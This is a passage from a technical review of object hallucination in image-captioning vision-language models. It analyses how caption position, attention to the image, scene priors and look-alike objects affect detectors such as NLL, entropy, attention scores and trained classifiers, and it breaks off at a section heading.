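Another explanation is that the model's attention to the image fades. In each attention head, the weights on all the earlier tokens add up to 1, so the image's share can shrink just because there is more text. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image with 576 tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly, the image would get 92% of it with 50 tokens of text and 79% with 150. MiniGPT-4 uses only 32 image tokens, so the image's share would fall from 39% to 18%. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, but the calculation shows why we should expect some decline.

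Zohrabi and colleagues found that in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image fell with position in the caption for both real and hallucinated objects. For first mentions, attention fell quickly in the first ten layers and stayed fairly stable in the last ten.

Attention to the image seems to affect hallucination. *Devils in Middle Layers* describes a method that strengthens this attention while the model generates a caption. With a medium setting, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions that contained a hallucinated object fell from 53.0% to 25.0%. The F1 score, which combines the accuracy of the named objects with how many of the image's objects the caption covers, hardly changed (from 76.7% to 76.1%). A stronger setting lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object to 1.0%, but the F1 score fell to 49.3%.

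These results don't show whether the method removed more late errors than early ones, which is what the fading explanation predicts. Interfering with attention can also damage the text. In a test by Zohrabi and colleagues, it raised the average length of the longest repeated passage in a caption from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens. Repetition leaves less room in a caption for new objects, real or invented.

Zheng and colleagues found almost the same AUROC for position in MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. This is weak evidence against the idea that late errors occur because the growing text dilutes attention to the image. If dilution alone were the cause, late errors should be much more typical of MiniGPT-4, which has only 32 image tokens. The evidence is weak because the models differ in many other ways.

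The remaining explanation, suggested by Chen and colleagues, is that models name large, obvious objects first and leave small ones for later. Small objects are harder to recognise, so models get more of them wrong. On this account, late words are risky because they name small objects, and the same objects would be just as risky at the start of the caption.

A LLaVA-1.5 caption printed by Zohrabi and colleagues moves from large objects to small ones. It begins with a three-tiered cake on a dining table and a woman sitting at the table, then adds a bowl, a cup, a spoon, a chair and a vase. Their detector removed all five of these later objects as hallucinations, but because it uses position itself, the removals aren't independent evidence that late objects are false.

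### Testing length against context

Zheng and colleagues tested whether caption length itself causes hallucinations. Using 500 COCO images, they changed the models' input without asking for longer captions.

In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area and adjusted the annotations to match. In another, they kept the full image but put two sentences describing it into the prompt, then asked the model to describe other details. Hallucinated objects appeared earlier in the caption in both experiments, and adding more descriptive sentences to the prompt moved their average position earlier still.

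They conclude that the model runs out of objects it can recognise, then adds plausible ones to complete the description without repeating itself. Suppose a model names ten objects per caption and always starts with those it recognises. If it recognises eight, the ninth and tenth are invented. If cropping the image leaves only five recognisable objects and the model still names ten, the inventions begin with the sixth.

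The cropping result is more informative than the result with longer prompts. Cropping an image adds no text to the input, so neither accumulated text nor fading attention explains why errors would come sooner. Longer prompts add text, put more tokens between the image and the answer, and use up the easy objects, so all three explanations predict earlier errors.

Zheng and colleagues also gave each model five different prompts for the same image and checked which inventions recurred. Hallucinated objects that appeared in only one of the five captions made up about 30% of the total on average. This suggests that many inventions depend on the image rather than being random errors that build up in a particular caption. But the total counts an object once for each caption it appears in, which gives recurring objects more weight. If one object appears in all five captions and five others appear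 once each, the single appearances make up 50% of the total, although five of the six different objects never recurred.

Within a caption, the attention maps of two hallucinated objects were more alike than those of two real ones. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that attention becomes diffuse when the model has nothing new to describe. Position could also distort this comparison, because hallucinated objects cluster late in the caption and so tend to be close together, and a model may attend to the image in similar ways at neighbouring words.

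### Moving a word earlier

Chen and colleagues tested which detection scores depend on position by changing where an object appeared in the caption while keeping the sentence that mentioned it. They used objects from the fifth sentence onwards and recomputed each score after two kinds of edit.

1. They removed all the sentences before the one that names the object. The object moves to the start of the caption, and the model no longer has the earlier description.
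2. They replaced those sentences with neutral text of about the same length. The object stays roughly where it was, but the model again loses the earlier description.

The neutral text came from eight sentences of 11 to 47 tokens each. The shortest was "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced."

Removal changes both the position and the information in the text, while replacement changes mainly the information. The difference between the two therefore estimates the effect of position alone. If $\Delta$ is the average change in a score, the share due to position is

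$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}} - \Delta_{\text{replace}}}{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}$$

For example, if a score rises by 0.50 after removal and by 0.27 after replacement, position accounts for 0.23 of the 0.50, or 46%.

The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-13B. The Prelim Attention Score (PAS) sums the attention from the object's token to the earlier words of the caption. Contextual Lens compares the hidden state of the object's token with those of the image patches.

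| Score | Suspicion when the earlier sentences are gone | Share of the change due to position |
|---|---|---|
| PAS | falls | 98% |
| SVAR | falls | 93% |
| GLSim | falls | 67% |
| Contextual Lens | falls | 20% |
| NLL | rises | 46% |
| Entropy | stays level or rises | mostly due to the lost text |

The two attention scores, SVAR and PAS, behave almost like a count of the preceding tokens. In Chen and colleagues' blank-image test on the same model, both scores still separated hallucinated objects from real ones nearly as well as they did with the original images, so they can't have depended much on the image.

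Attention scores in newer models depend less on position. For Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma, removing the earlier sentences had a smaller effect compared with the change in position. With a blank image, SVAR got worse for Qwen3-VL and Gemma, and PAS got worse for InternVL2.

Unlike the attention scores, NLL and entropy make an object look equally or more suspicious when it moves to the start of the caption. Chen and colleagues suggest that NLL and entropy measure how well a word fits the preceding text. After several sentences about a kitchen, "refrigerator" is easy to predict. Without those sentences, the model has less context and assigns the word a lower probability.

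The 46% figure for NLL may partly reflect awkward wording. In one caption printed by Chen and colleagues, the fourth sentence begins "In addition to the dining area, the garage also contains". If that sentence opened the caption, it would refer back to a dining area that hadn't been mentioned. The model may assign its words low probability because descriptions don't normally start that way. This problem is more obvious when the earlier sentences are removed than when they are replaced with neutral ones. Chen and colleagues also note that the neutral sentences still carry a little information about the scene.

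For detection, the direction of the effect matters more than its exact size. Invented objects come late, and a late position seems to lower NLL, so position makes them look less suspicious by NLL but more suspicious by SVAR and PAS.

### Asking for small objects first

If errors tend to come late only because models leave small objects until last, a prompt that reverses the order should move the errors to the start of the caption. Chen and colleagues told the models to begin with the least obvious, smallest or hardest-to-see elements and then describe the most prominent objects. A visually impaired person who wants help with details might make such a request.

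In LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions, hallucinated objects then appeared much earlier. To compare the scores fairly, Chen and colleagues mainly used objects that the model named under both prompts. Position did no better than NLL and entropy on these objects. SVAR and PAS had been among the best scores by AUROC in the original setting, but here they fell close to the level of guessing. They ranked behind GLSim, Contextual Lens and Internal Confidence, a score that measures how well the image's hidden states predict the object word.

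Among the other models, the performance of SVAR and PAS fell most with InstructBLIP and both versions of LLaVA-1.5, and less with Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma. Chen and colleagues expect that other prompts or tasks could cause similar failures in the last three.

The prompt that asked for the most obvious objects first had a small effect in the expected direction. The AUROC of position rose from 73.9% to 77.1% for Qwen3-VL and from 72.2% to 75.1% for Gemma. It also rose slightly for InternVL2 and LLaVA-1.5-13B, but fell from 88.5% to 87.4% for InstructBLIP. Most models probably name the most obvious objects first anyway, so the prompt changes little.

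These results favour the explanation based on the order of objects. If late errors came from accumulated text or fading attention alone, they would have stayed late whatever the model described first. The prompt doesn't rule out these other causes, which may still add to the risk of error for an object that is hard to see and comes at the end of a long caption.

Detectors that learn from labelled examples can pick up the same shortcut. Zohrabi and colleagues tested detectors on hallucinated objects from tokens 10 to 30 and real objects from tokens 110 to 130, which reverses the usual pattern. An ordinarily trained network was right 52.7% of the time, barely above chance. Their training method, which balances the two classes at each position, reached 62.3%.

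### How position creates an attention gap

Position can also make two groups look different when they aren't. *Devils in Middle Layers* reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends more to the image when it writes real objects, with an average SVAR of 1.70 for 4,397 real object words and 1.25 for 1,842 hallucinated ones. LLaVA-1.5-13B, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra showed gaps in the same direction. The gaps were statistically significant in all four models, but the tests pooled words from every part of the caption.

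Zohrabi and colleagues repeated the comparison separately at each position, using a similar attention measure on LLaVA-1.5-7B. At most positions, hallucinated objects received at least as much attention as real ones. When they pooled the positions, real objects again received more. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups disappears or reverses when the data are split into subgroups.

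The following made-up numbers show how it happens:

| Part of the caption | Real objects | Mean attention, real | Hallucinated objects | Mean attention, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 800 | 0.30 | 40 | 0.32 |
| Second half | 200 | 0.15 | 160 | 0.17 |
| Whole caption | 1,000 | 0.27 | 200 | 0.20 |

Hallucinated objects get slightly more attention than real ones in each half of the caption. But 80% of the hallucinated objects are in the second half, where attention is low for every word, while 80% of the real objects are in the first half. The average over the whole caption is therefore higher for real objects, at 0.27 compared with 0.20.

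Repetition explains the small gap that remains within each half. Zohrabi and colleagues found that models attend more to the image when they first mention an object, even if the object is invented. Real objects are repeated more often than invented ones, which lowers their average attention to the image.

In the example, suppose that repeats make up a fifth of the mentions of real objects in the first half of the caption and half in the second. Suppose also that first mentions receive attention of 0.32 in the first half and 0.17 in the second, and that repeats receive 0.22 and 0.13, whether or not the object exists. The averages for real objects are then the 0.30 and 0.15 in the table. Attention in this example depends only on position and repetition, so it contains no information about whether an object is real.

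Among first mentions at the same position in the caption, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. In the last ten layers, hallucinated objects sometimes received more attention than real ones. This result is for attention averaged over many heads and layers, so individual heads may still carry information that is lost in the average.

At a given position, low attention to the image doesn't distinguish invented objects from real ones, which weakens one version of the fading explanation. The general decline in attention could still make every late word more likely to be wrong.

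### Would confidence still work at equal positions?

None of these papers compares confidence for real and invented objects at equal positions in its main analyses. Zohrabi and colleagues compare attention at equal positions, but not NLL or entropy. Chen and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues compare confidence and position as competing detectors. These papers therefore leave open how much of the confidence gap would remain if real and invented objects appeared at the same point in the caption.

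Position could distort this gap in either direction. Suppose invented objects have an NLL 0.5 higher than real ones at any given position, and the objects are distributed as in the attention example, with 80% of real ones in the first half and 80% of invented ones in the second. Real objects in the first half have an NLL of 1.0. The measured gap then depends on how NLL changes between the two halves:

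| Change in NLL from first to second half | Mean NLL, real | Mean NLL, invented | Measured gap | Gap at equal positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.94 | 1.26 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +0.3 | 1.06 | 1.74 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The experiments that removed earlier sentences support the top row. More preceding text makes a word easier to predict, so position would hide part of the gap between real and invented objects. But if late objects are smaller and harder to recognise, the model should be less certain about them even when they are real, which would widen the gap, as in the bottom row. Both effects probably operate, but these results don't show which is larger. Counting repeated mentions would also widen the measured gap, because they are easy to predict and mostly real.

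There is good evidence that NLL and entropy don't merely track position. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, their correlation with position was at most 0.43, compared with at least 0.70 for SVAR, PAS, GLSim and Contextual Lens. The blank-image test is stronger evidence, because both scores dropped to chance even though every word stayed in its original place. A score that worked only through position would have kept working.

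It is less clear how much confidence adds once position is known. In one test, Zohrabi and colleagues gave their detector only position and repetition, and it reached an AUROC of 81.7%. Adding three confidence measures, including entropy, raised this to 82.8%. This 1.1-point increase may underestimate what confidence adds, because they replaced the detector's 4,096 attention inputs with random noise, and a network can easily fail to use three useful inputs among thousands of useless ones.

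Researchers could run a direct test on existing captions. They would compare each hallucinated object only with real objects that appear within about ten tokens of it, count only first mentions, and compute the AUROC of NLL and entropy from those pairs. Early hallucinations are rare, so the test would need many captions to give useful results for the first few sentences.

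## Why are some invented objects stated with high confidence?

A model can invent an object and still give its name a probability of 0.9, because token probability measures how likely a word is to come next, not whether the object is in the image. The two are usually correlated, since a clearly visible object makes its name likely, but the preceding text or a misread image can also make a word likely. NLL and entropy tend to miss these high-confidence errors wherever they occur in the caption.

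### What the text predicts and what the image adds

Captioning models learn by predicting the next word of existing text. Suppose "fork" correctly continues "a plate of broccoli and a" for 80 of 100 photographs. A model that can't identify the cutlery should then give "fork" a probability of 0.80. Under greedy decoding, it writes "fork" for all 100 photographs and invents 20 forks, each with a probability of 0.80, even though that probability matches how often the word is correct.

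Comparing the probability with the one the model gives for a blank image shows where the confidence comes from. The log-ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, measures how much the image adds. Here are four made-up cases:

| Object word | Probability with the image | Probability with a blank image | NLL with the image | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
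| "Fork", invented | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| "Kite", real | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 2.48 |
| "Fork", real | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| "Kite", invented (a gull) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 2.48 |

The invented fork has a lower NLL than the real kite, so it looks more trustworthy. The log-ratio reverses this ranking, because the image hardly changed the probability of "fork" but made "kite" twelve times as likely.

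The log-ratio also has weaknesses. The real fork in the third row has a log-ratio of only 0.19, because the preceding text already made the word likely and the image added little. A cut-off of 0.5 would flag both forks. In the last row, the model has mistaken a gull for a kite, and all the numbers for this false kite match those of the real one. No score computed from these two probabilities could distinguish the two kites.

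### Objects that belong in the scene

*Overthinking Causes Hallucination* includes a LLaVA-1.5 caption with an invented toaster: "The kitchen is well-equipped with various appliances, including a microwave, oven, and toaster". A toaster is a natural way to finish that list, whether or not the photograph shows one. In another caption, the model describes a party and says the room is furnished with a couch, which isn't there.

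Captioning models made such errors long before LLaVA. Rohrbach and colleagues found in 2018 that furniture accounted for 20–50% of hallucinated objects, and that nearly every model invented dining tables more often than anything else. Most invented objects suited the scene. Models tended to invent laptops in photographs with a cat and chairs in photographs with a dog. The co-occurrence score in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* was an attempt to measure such pairings.

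*Overthinking Causes Hallucination* also tracks the leading candidate for the next word through successive layers of the network. When a caption of a living room reaches "furnished with a", the candidates are "table", "chair", "television" and finally "couch". For a desk with a keyboard and mouse, they are "keyboard", "mouse" and "remote". These are a few selected examples, but they show the scene narrowing the choice to things that usually belong there.

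To find cases where the scene strongly suggests an object, the paper matches each caption to one of 21 scene labels, such as "kitchen" or "beach", and selects objects whose names are close in meaning to that label. On these cases, the attention score SVAR had an AUROC of 76.9%, compared with 85.1% in the paper's general comparison, and its F1 score fell from 69.4% to 48.9%. SVAR often misclassified invented objects as real because the model's attention to the image was high when it generated them. A model can therefore invent an object that fits the scene even when its attention to the image is high.

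The selection method is crude because closeness in meaning isn't the same as likelihood, and because the scene label comes from the model's own caption, which may be wrong. The test also covers attention rather than token probability, so it can't show how much a strong scene prior weakens NLL or entropy as signals of hallucination.

*Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) sorts tokens by how the image affects them. Most hallucinated objects, and most real ones, are in tokens that the image hardly affects. The hallucinated ones often appear in common combinations of objects. In one example, the image affects the first token of a name, "N", and the last, "console", but none of the tokens in between, which usually occur together. A probability that doesn't depend on the image is therefore poor evidence that a word is false, as with the real fork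 above.

### Look-alikes

Describing the gull as a kite is a different kind of error. In a caption such as "A child runs along the beach with a kite overhead", the confidence comes from the vectors that the vision encoder produced from the image, since the text alone would not make "kite" especially likely. If those vectors represent a kite, the language part of the model can't correct them because it has no other access to the photograph.

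Look-alikes don't always produce confident errors. In the study by Xiao and Wang, for example, entropy was high when a model mistook candles for a cake. NLL and entropy should flag a look-alike when the resemblance is partial and several words remain plausible, but not when the encoder's output clearly favours the wrong object.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, tested errors from co-occurrence and from visual similarity separately. They edited 500 COCO images with FLUX, an image-generating model. To test co-occurrence, they had GPT-5 name three objects likely to appear in each scene and added them to the description that guided the edit. To test similarity, they kept the description unchanged and made small random changes to the image. People checked 2,000 edited images for errors and kept 502. The LVLMs then answered questions such as "Is there a seagull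 in the image?"

Larger and better-trained language models reduced co-occurrence errors, while stronger vision encoders and higher image resolution reduced confusion between similar objects. This supports treating co-occurrence and visual similarity as separate causes of error. However, the evidence comes from questions about edited images, and He and colleagues did not measure the models' confidence in captions.

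If look-alikes cause some errors, giving the image more influence won't remove those errors and could make them worse. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* reports that emphasising the tokens that the image supports helped the model recognise more objects but also raised the hallucination rate. Misread images could explain this rise, but the model may also have simply named more objects and so had more chances to be wrong.

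### One false statement leads to another

Suppose a photograph shows a man at a desk with an open book, and the model writes: "A man is working on a laptop at his desk. Next to the laptop is a mouse." It might give "laptop" a probability of 0.40, because the book was hard to make out. After the first sentence, "mouse" might have a probability of 0.90. Both objects are invented, but NLL flags only the laptop.

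The model assigns high confidence to the second error because it is consistent with the first. A person who checked the flagged laptop would probably notice the mouse too, but a program that scores each object separately would miss it. This is also the hardest case for the log-ratio, because "mouse" would still be likely given a blank image and the same preceding text. The log-ratio would therefore be close to zero, as it is for a real mouse beside a real laptop.

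A model may be uncertain about a connecting word such as "and" rather than about an object. After "a plate of broccoli", it might give "and" a probability of 0.52 and a full stop 0.48. Once it has written "and", it might give "a" 0.95 and then "fork" 0.85. The only close decision was whether to continue the sentence, and the NLL and entropy of "fork" don't reflect that decision.

*TruthPrInt* (2025) looked for low confidence earlier in the sentence by taking the lowest confidence among the tokens before each object. Over 500 samples, it reports that this minimum was significantly larger for hallucinated objects than for real ones, and concludes that low-confidence tokens tend to precede hallucinations. That conclusion doesn't follow from the stated result, because a larger minimum means more confidence. The paper may have reported a measure of uncertainty under the wrong name, but as written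 it doesn't settle whether low confidence precedes hallucinations.

Asking about an object separately removes the influence of the earlier text. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) asked a model directly about individual objects that the model had mentioned in its captions. The direct answers were more accurate than the captions. Since the image was the same, the caption task must have contributed to some of the errors. A direct question also removes the general influence of the scene, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of an earlier false statement.

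### Real objects that look doubtful

The text also causes the opposite error, low confidence in a real object. The less likely the text makes a word, the more evidence the image must supply. If "kite" has a probability of 0.05 with a blank image, the image must add 2.48 to its log probability to raise the probability to 0.60. A word that starts at 0.001 needs 6.40 to reach the same level. At 0.60, the word's NLL is still 0.51, three times that of the invented fork. NLL therefore tends to flag real objects that are unusual for their surroundings, which may be the ones readers most want to know about. It also tends to flag objects with rare names, when the model splits its probability between, say, "heron" and "bird".

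Small objects are also at a disadvantage because they provide less visual evidence. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) had several models describe 500 images from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, and matched the object words to the outlined objects. The average object size fell steadily over the course of the caption. A program that flags doubtful words will therefore raise many of its false alarms near the end of a caption, although the longer context there makes some words easier to predict.

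Missing annotations can hide these false alarms. If an annotator overlooks a small cup on a shelf and the model mentions it with a probability of 0.30, NLL flags the cup and CHAIR labels it hallucinated, so the false alarm counts as a correct detection. If the model mentions the overlooked cup confidently, NLL doesn't flag it, and the same labelling error counts as a missed hallucination. Missing annotations can therefore raise or lower the measured AUROC, depending on whether annotators mainly overlook objects that are also hard for models to see.

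### Which errors survive a blank image?

Chen and colleagues used a blank image to separate hallucinations that the text alone can explain from the rest. They gave the model its own finished caption with a plain grey image and checked which token it predicted at the position of each hallucinated object. They classed a hallucination as language-based if the model still predicted the same object, and as image-sensitive if the prediction changed. They chose grey because it is closer than black or white to the average pixel value of photographs, and used a blank image rather than none because the internal-signal scores cannot be computed without an image.

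They then tested the detection scores on each group. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five internal-signal scores beat NLL and entropy on language-based hallucinations, by 12 to 24 percentage points of AUPRC. On image-sensitive hallucinations, NLL and entropy matched the best internal-signal score and beat some of the others by up to 11 points. The other models showed a similar pattern. For Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, the output-only scores beat every internal-signal score on image-sensitive hallucinations.

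A word's position in the caption explains part of the gap on language-based hallucinations, since position could also outperform NLL and entropy on them. It can't explain the whole gap, because Internal Confidence doesn't depend on position and also had a clear lead. Internal Confidence uses the highest probability that any image patch gives to the object word. If only the text suggests a fork, no patch should give "fork" a high probability. But if the image contains something that looks like a fork, some patches may do so, and the score then fails. Chen and colleagues suggest this as a reason internal-signal scores lose their advantage on image-sensitive errors.

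In Chen and colleagues' other blank-image test, NLL and entropy fell to chance or below for LLaVA-1.5-13B, and results were similar for the other models. Internal Confidence also fell to about chance, while GLSim and Contextual Lens stayed slightly above it for most models. So NLL and entropy need the image to detect hallucinated objects, but they are weakest on the errors that don't depend on it.

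A made-up example with four objects shows how both results can hold:

| Object | Probability with the image | Probability with a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, real | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Kite, real | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Fork, invented, language-based | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Vase, invented, image-sensitive | 0.40 | 0.06 |

With the image, the invented object has a lower probability than the real one in three of the four pairs, so NLL has an AUROC of 75%. The AUROC is 100% for the vase alone and 50% for the fork alone. With the blank image, the real objects lose most of their probability, while the fork loses very little. The AUROC falls to 25% because the invented object now has the lower probability in only one pair, the vase and one of the real objects.

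NLL works in this example mainly because the image raises the probability of real objects. Without the image, NLL measures only how predictable each word is from the text. Invented objects can be more predictable than real ones, so a below-chance result is unsurprising.

The log-ratio can't simply replace NLL, because it would miss the vase. The image raised the vase's probability from 0.06 to 0.40, a log-ratio of 1.90, which would count as strong support. NLL detects the vase but misses the fork, which the log-ratio detects.

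### What the partition can and can't separate

The language-based group is the more clearly defined of the two, because if a model still predicts an object when given a grey image, the text is enough to produce it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the other group is mixed, since a plain grey image is unlike anything in normal use and a prediction may change for that reason rather than because the original error was visual. They therefore base their main claim on the language-based group.

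Even there, the image may contribute to a prediction that the text alone would be enough to produce. A model might write "fork" both because forks go with plates and because a shiny napkin ring looks like one. It would still predict "fork" with the grey image, so the error would count as language-based, although the model had also misread the photograph.

The test also keeps the earlier caption text, which may correctly describe a scene that suggests a typical object or may contain a false statement. It would therefore count both the toaster in the kitchen and the mouse beside the invented laptop as language-based. Separating the two cases would require correcting the laptop error and checking whether the mouse disappears.

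Part of the difference between the groups probably comes from how the partition works. An object that stays the top prediction with a grey image must have strong support from the text, so its NLL with the original image will tend to be low. A word that narrowly beat its competitors can lose its place after a small disturbance, so words with a high NLL will tend to end up in the image-sensitive group. The partition therefore partly sorts hallucinated objects by whether NLL catches them. This doesn't undermine the finding that internal-signal scores detect many errors that NLL misses, but it makes NLL's good results on image-sensitive errors less impressive.

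The cut also ignores how much a word's probability changes. If "fork" drops from 0.85 to 0.45 but remains the top word, it is classed as language-based. If it drops from 0.45 to 0.43 and another word overtakes it, it is classed as image-sensitive, even though the change in log probability is fourteen times as large in the first case. Using the log-ratio instead would avoid this problem and show how each detection score's performance changes as the text's influence grows.

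*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* takes this more gradual approach. It removes the image and tracks how the token distribution changes, but it shows the comparison for only one image and one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. One example can illustrate the mechanism but not show how common it is.

### Confidence in whole responses

The image seems to matter less when researchers average confidence over a whole response. In *LookBack*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose the best of several responses to the same image. They sampled 25 responses for each of 1,000 visual questions and 1,000 captioning tasks, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They measured confidence with Self-Certainty, which is how far the distribution at each step is from giving every token the same probability, averaged over the response. It is closely related to entropy,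 but higher values mean more confidence.

Removing the image hardly changed the distribution of Self-Certainty scores. Selecting responses by this score also gave the same result with and without the image in 36–64% of cases, compared with 4% for random selection. But the selected response changed in at least 36% of cases, and in 64% for one combination of model and task, so Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the image barely affects the selection is too strong.

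Stronger evidence comes from a test on LLaVA-1.5-7B that replaced each image with a random one and measured how much better Self-Certainty still did than a random choice. It kept about half of its advantage on the visual questions and essentially all of it on captions, so agreement with the picture was not what helped it choose better captions.

This is compatible with the finding that NLL and entropy fall to chance without the image, because Chen and colleagues score only object words, while Self-Certainty averages over every token. Suppose a caption has 100 tokens, 8 of which name objects, and removing the image raises the NLL of each of those 8 tokens by 1. The average NLL rises by only 0.08, and it rises by a similar amount for every other caption of the same picture. The ranking then depends mostly on how predictable the rest of the wording is.

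Cho and colleagues' analysis by part of speech supports this explanation. Self-Certainty was below average for nouns, adjectives and numerals, and above average for articles, pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. A fluent caption with many easy function words can therefore score well regardless of which objects it names. A cut-off for flagging objects should be based on the scores of other object words, because even real objects look doubtful when compared with all words.

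LookBack, their alternative, combines the probability of each token with the attention that the model pays to the image. Let $p_t$ be the token probability and $A_t$ the share of attention on the image at that step, averaged over all layers and heads. The score of a token is

$$u_t = \ln p_t + \alpha \ln A_t$$

and the score of a response is an average in which tokens with more attention to the image count for more:

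$$S = \frac{\sum_t A_t^{\lambda}\, u_t}{\sum_t A_t^{\lambda}}$$

$\alpha$ determines how much attention matters for each token, and $\lambda$ determines how unequally the tokens are weighted. Suppose the invented fork has a probability of 0.85 and an attention share of 0.10, and the real kite has 0.60 and 0.30. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value for Qwen2.5-VL, the fork scores −1.31 and the kite −1.11, so the kite looks better supported. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the value for InternVL3-8B, the fork scores −0.74 and the kite −0.81, so the fork looks better supported.

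The table shows the F1 scores of the captions chosen from 25 candidates:

| Model | Random choice | Self-Certainty | LookBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.2% | 72.0% | 75.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.8% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

For Qwen2.5-VL, choosing the most confident of 25 captions was slightly worse than choosing one at random. LookBack improved on random choice for all three models, but only by 0.4 to 2.9 points. When LookBack and Self-Certainty chose different captions, people preferred LookBack's in 50.3% of judgements and Self-Certainty's in 35.0%. With a random image, LookBack lost at least 90% of its advantage over random choice, so it depends on having the right image, unlike Self-Certainty.

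These results concern whole responses, and LookBack may not work as well for single objects. Attention to the image declines over a caption for both real and invented objects, so $A_t$ would make real objects mentioned late look poorly supported. The opposite failure occurs in the strong scene-prior cases, where an invented object receives plenty of attention. Cho and colleagues also warn that a model can attend strongly to the image and still be wrong.

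### Information that the token probability leaves out

Even when a model states an invented object confidently, its network may contain signs of the error. *TruthLens* compared NLL with the hidden states from which the model computes its output. It used descriptions of 5,000 COCO images by LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, and collected the last layer's hidden state at each object token. It then applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the values that best separates two labelled groups. On the 20% of objects kept for testing, real and hallucinated objects were clearly separate, while their NLLs overlapped much more.

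The comparison favours the hidden-state method, because it learned from labelled examples and NLL did not. The method may also have learned to recognise late positions in the caption, as other trained detectors do. Still, the difference between the two questions would predict this gap. The output layer turns thousands of values into a probability for each word, and training rewards it for predicting words. That training doesn't push down the probability of "fork" as long as "fork" is usually the right guess.

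*TruthLens* trains the model to indicate whether an object is real through the probability of a token that it otherwise almost never writes, such as the marker for unknown words. The token's log probability at each object is the truthfulness score. With the paper's settings, training pushes this score towards −18 for real objects and −28 for invented ones. Both values are so low that the token has practically no chance of appearing in the caption. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method improved on the best earlier AUROC for COCO by more than 17%, after training on 4,000 labelled images. An output probability can therefore be a good signal of whether an object is real if it is trained for that purpose, but the probability of the object's own name is not.

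### How common are confident inventions?

None of these studies reports what share of hallucinated objects had a token probability above a stated level, such as 0.9. The AUROC allows a rough estimate of something similar, the share of invented objects that look less suspicious than a typical real one. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, and "typical" means the median, that share is

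$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. For the average AUROC of entropy in Chen and colleagues' main test, 71.9%, the formula gives about 21%. It gives 9% for InstructBLIP and 28% for InternVL2. By this estimate, about one in five invented objects comes with less uncertainty than half of the real ones.

A direct count of confident hallucinations would have to account for wrong labels, because real objects mislabelled as hallucinated would be concentrated among the confident cases. Suppose 20 of 100 objects labelled hallucinated are in fact real. If half of all real objects but only a tenth of invented ones have a probability above 0.9, the confident group contains 10 real objects and 8 invented ones, so more than half of it consists of labelling errors. The assumed error rate isn't extreme, since Wang and Lai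 attributed 29% of Qwen3-VL-8B's reported hallucinations to three kinds of miscount. Anyone measuring the share of hallucinations that are confident would need to check the confident cases against the photographs by hand.

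## What do the scores add when combined with other signals?

NLL and entropy miss many invented objects that the preceding text makes likely, while other scores miss different ones. A detector that uses several signals should therefore catch more than any single score. Such a detector is usually a small classifier trained on labelled captions. These classifiers reach AUROCs of around 90% on models from 2023, far above NLL or entropy alone, but how much confidence contributes is less clear. Removing confidence from one detector lowered its AUROC by only 0.6 percentage points, while adding it to another raised the AUPRC by 5 points.

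### MetaToken and its 42 features

*MetaToken* describes each object in a caption with 42 numbers: 8 measures of confidence, 32 of attention, the object's position, and the number of times the caption mentions it. It ranks these features using LASSO, a form of regression that adds features one at a time, starting with the most useful. The last column shows how early each feature entered the regression, averaged over models and datasets.

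| Feature | What it measures | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | how often the caption mentions the object | 1.4 |
| Image attention | average attention from the object's first token to the image, for each of 32 attention heads | 2.1 |
| Cumulated log probability | sum of the log probabilities from the start of the caption to the end of the object's name | 3.6 |
| Log probability | sum of the log probabilities of the object's tokens | 5.1 |
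| Variation ratio | 1 minus the highest probability | 6.9 |
| Variance | variance of the log probabilities over the vocabulary | 6.9 |
| Entropy | entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size | 7.3 |
| Probability difference | log probability of the top token minus that of the written token | 7.6 |
| Sequence score | cumulated log probability divided by the number of tokens so far | 8.0 |
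| Probability margin | 1 minus the top-two margin | 8.4 |
| Relative position | position of the object divided by caption length | 8.8 |

Four features were usually enough to reach nearly the same AUPRC as the full set. Several of the others repeat information, since six of the confidence measures describe the same step of the caption.

Relative position ranked last, although position alone is a strong detector. LASSO gives little weight to a feature that duplicates another, and the cumulated log probability probably substitutes for position. Each new token makes the sum more negative, so it partly reflects how many tokens the model has written. Occurrence also helps identify real objects, because captions repeat them more often, but the total number of mentions can't be counted until the caption is finished.

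### How the classifier produces a probability

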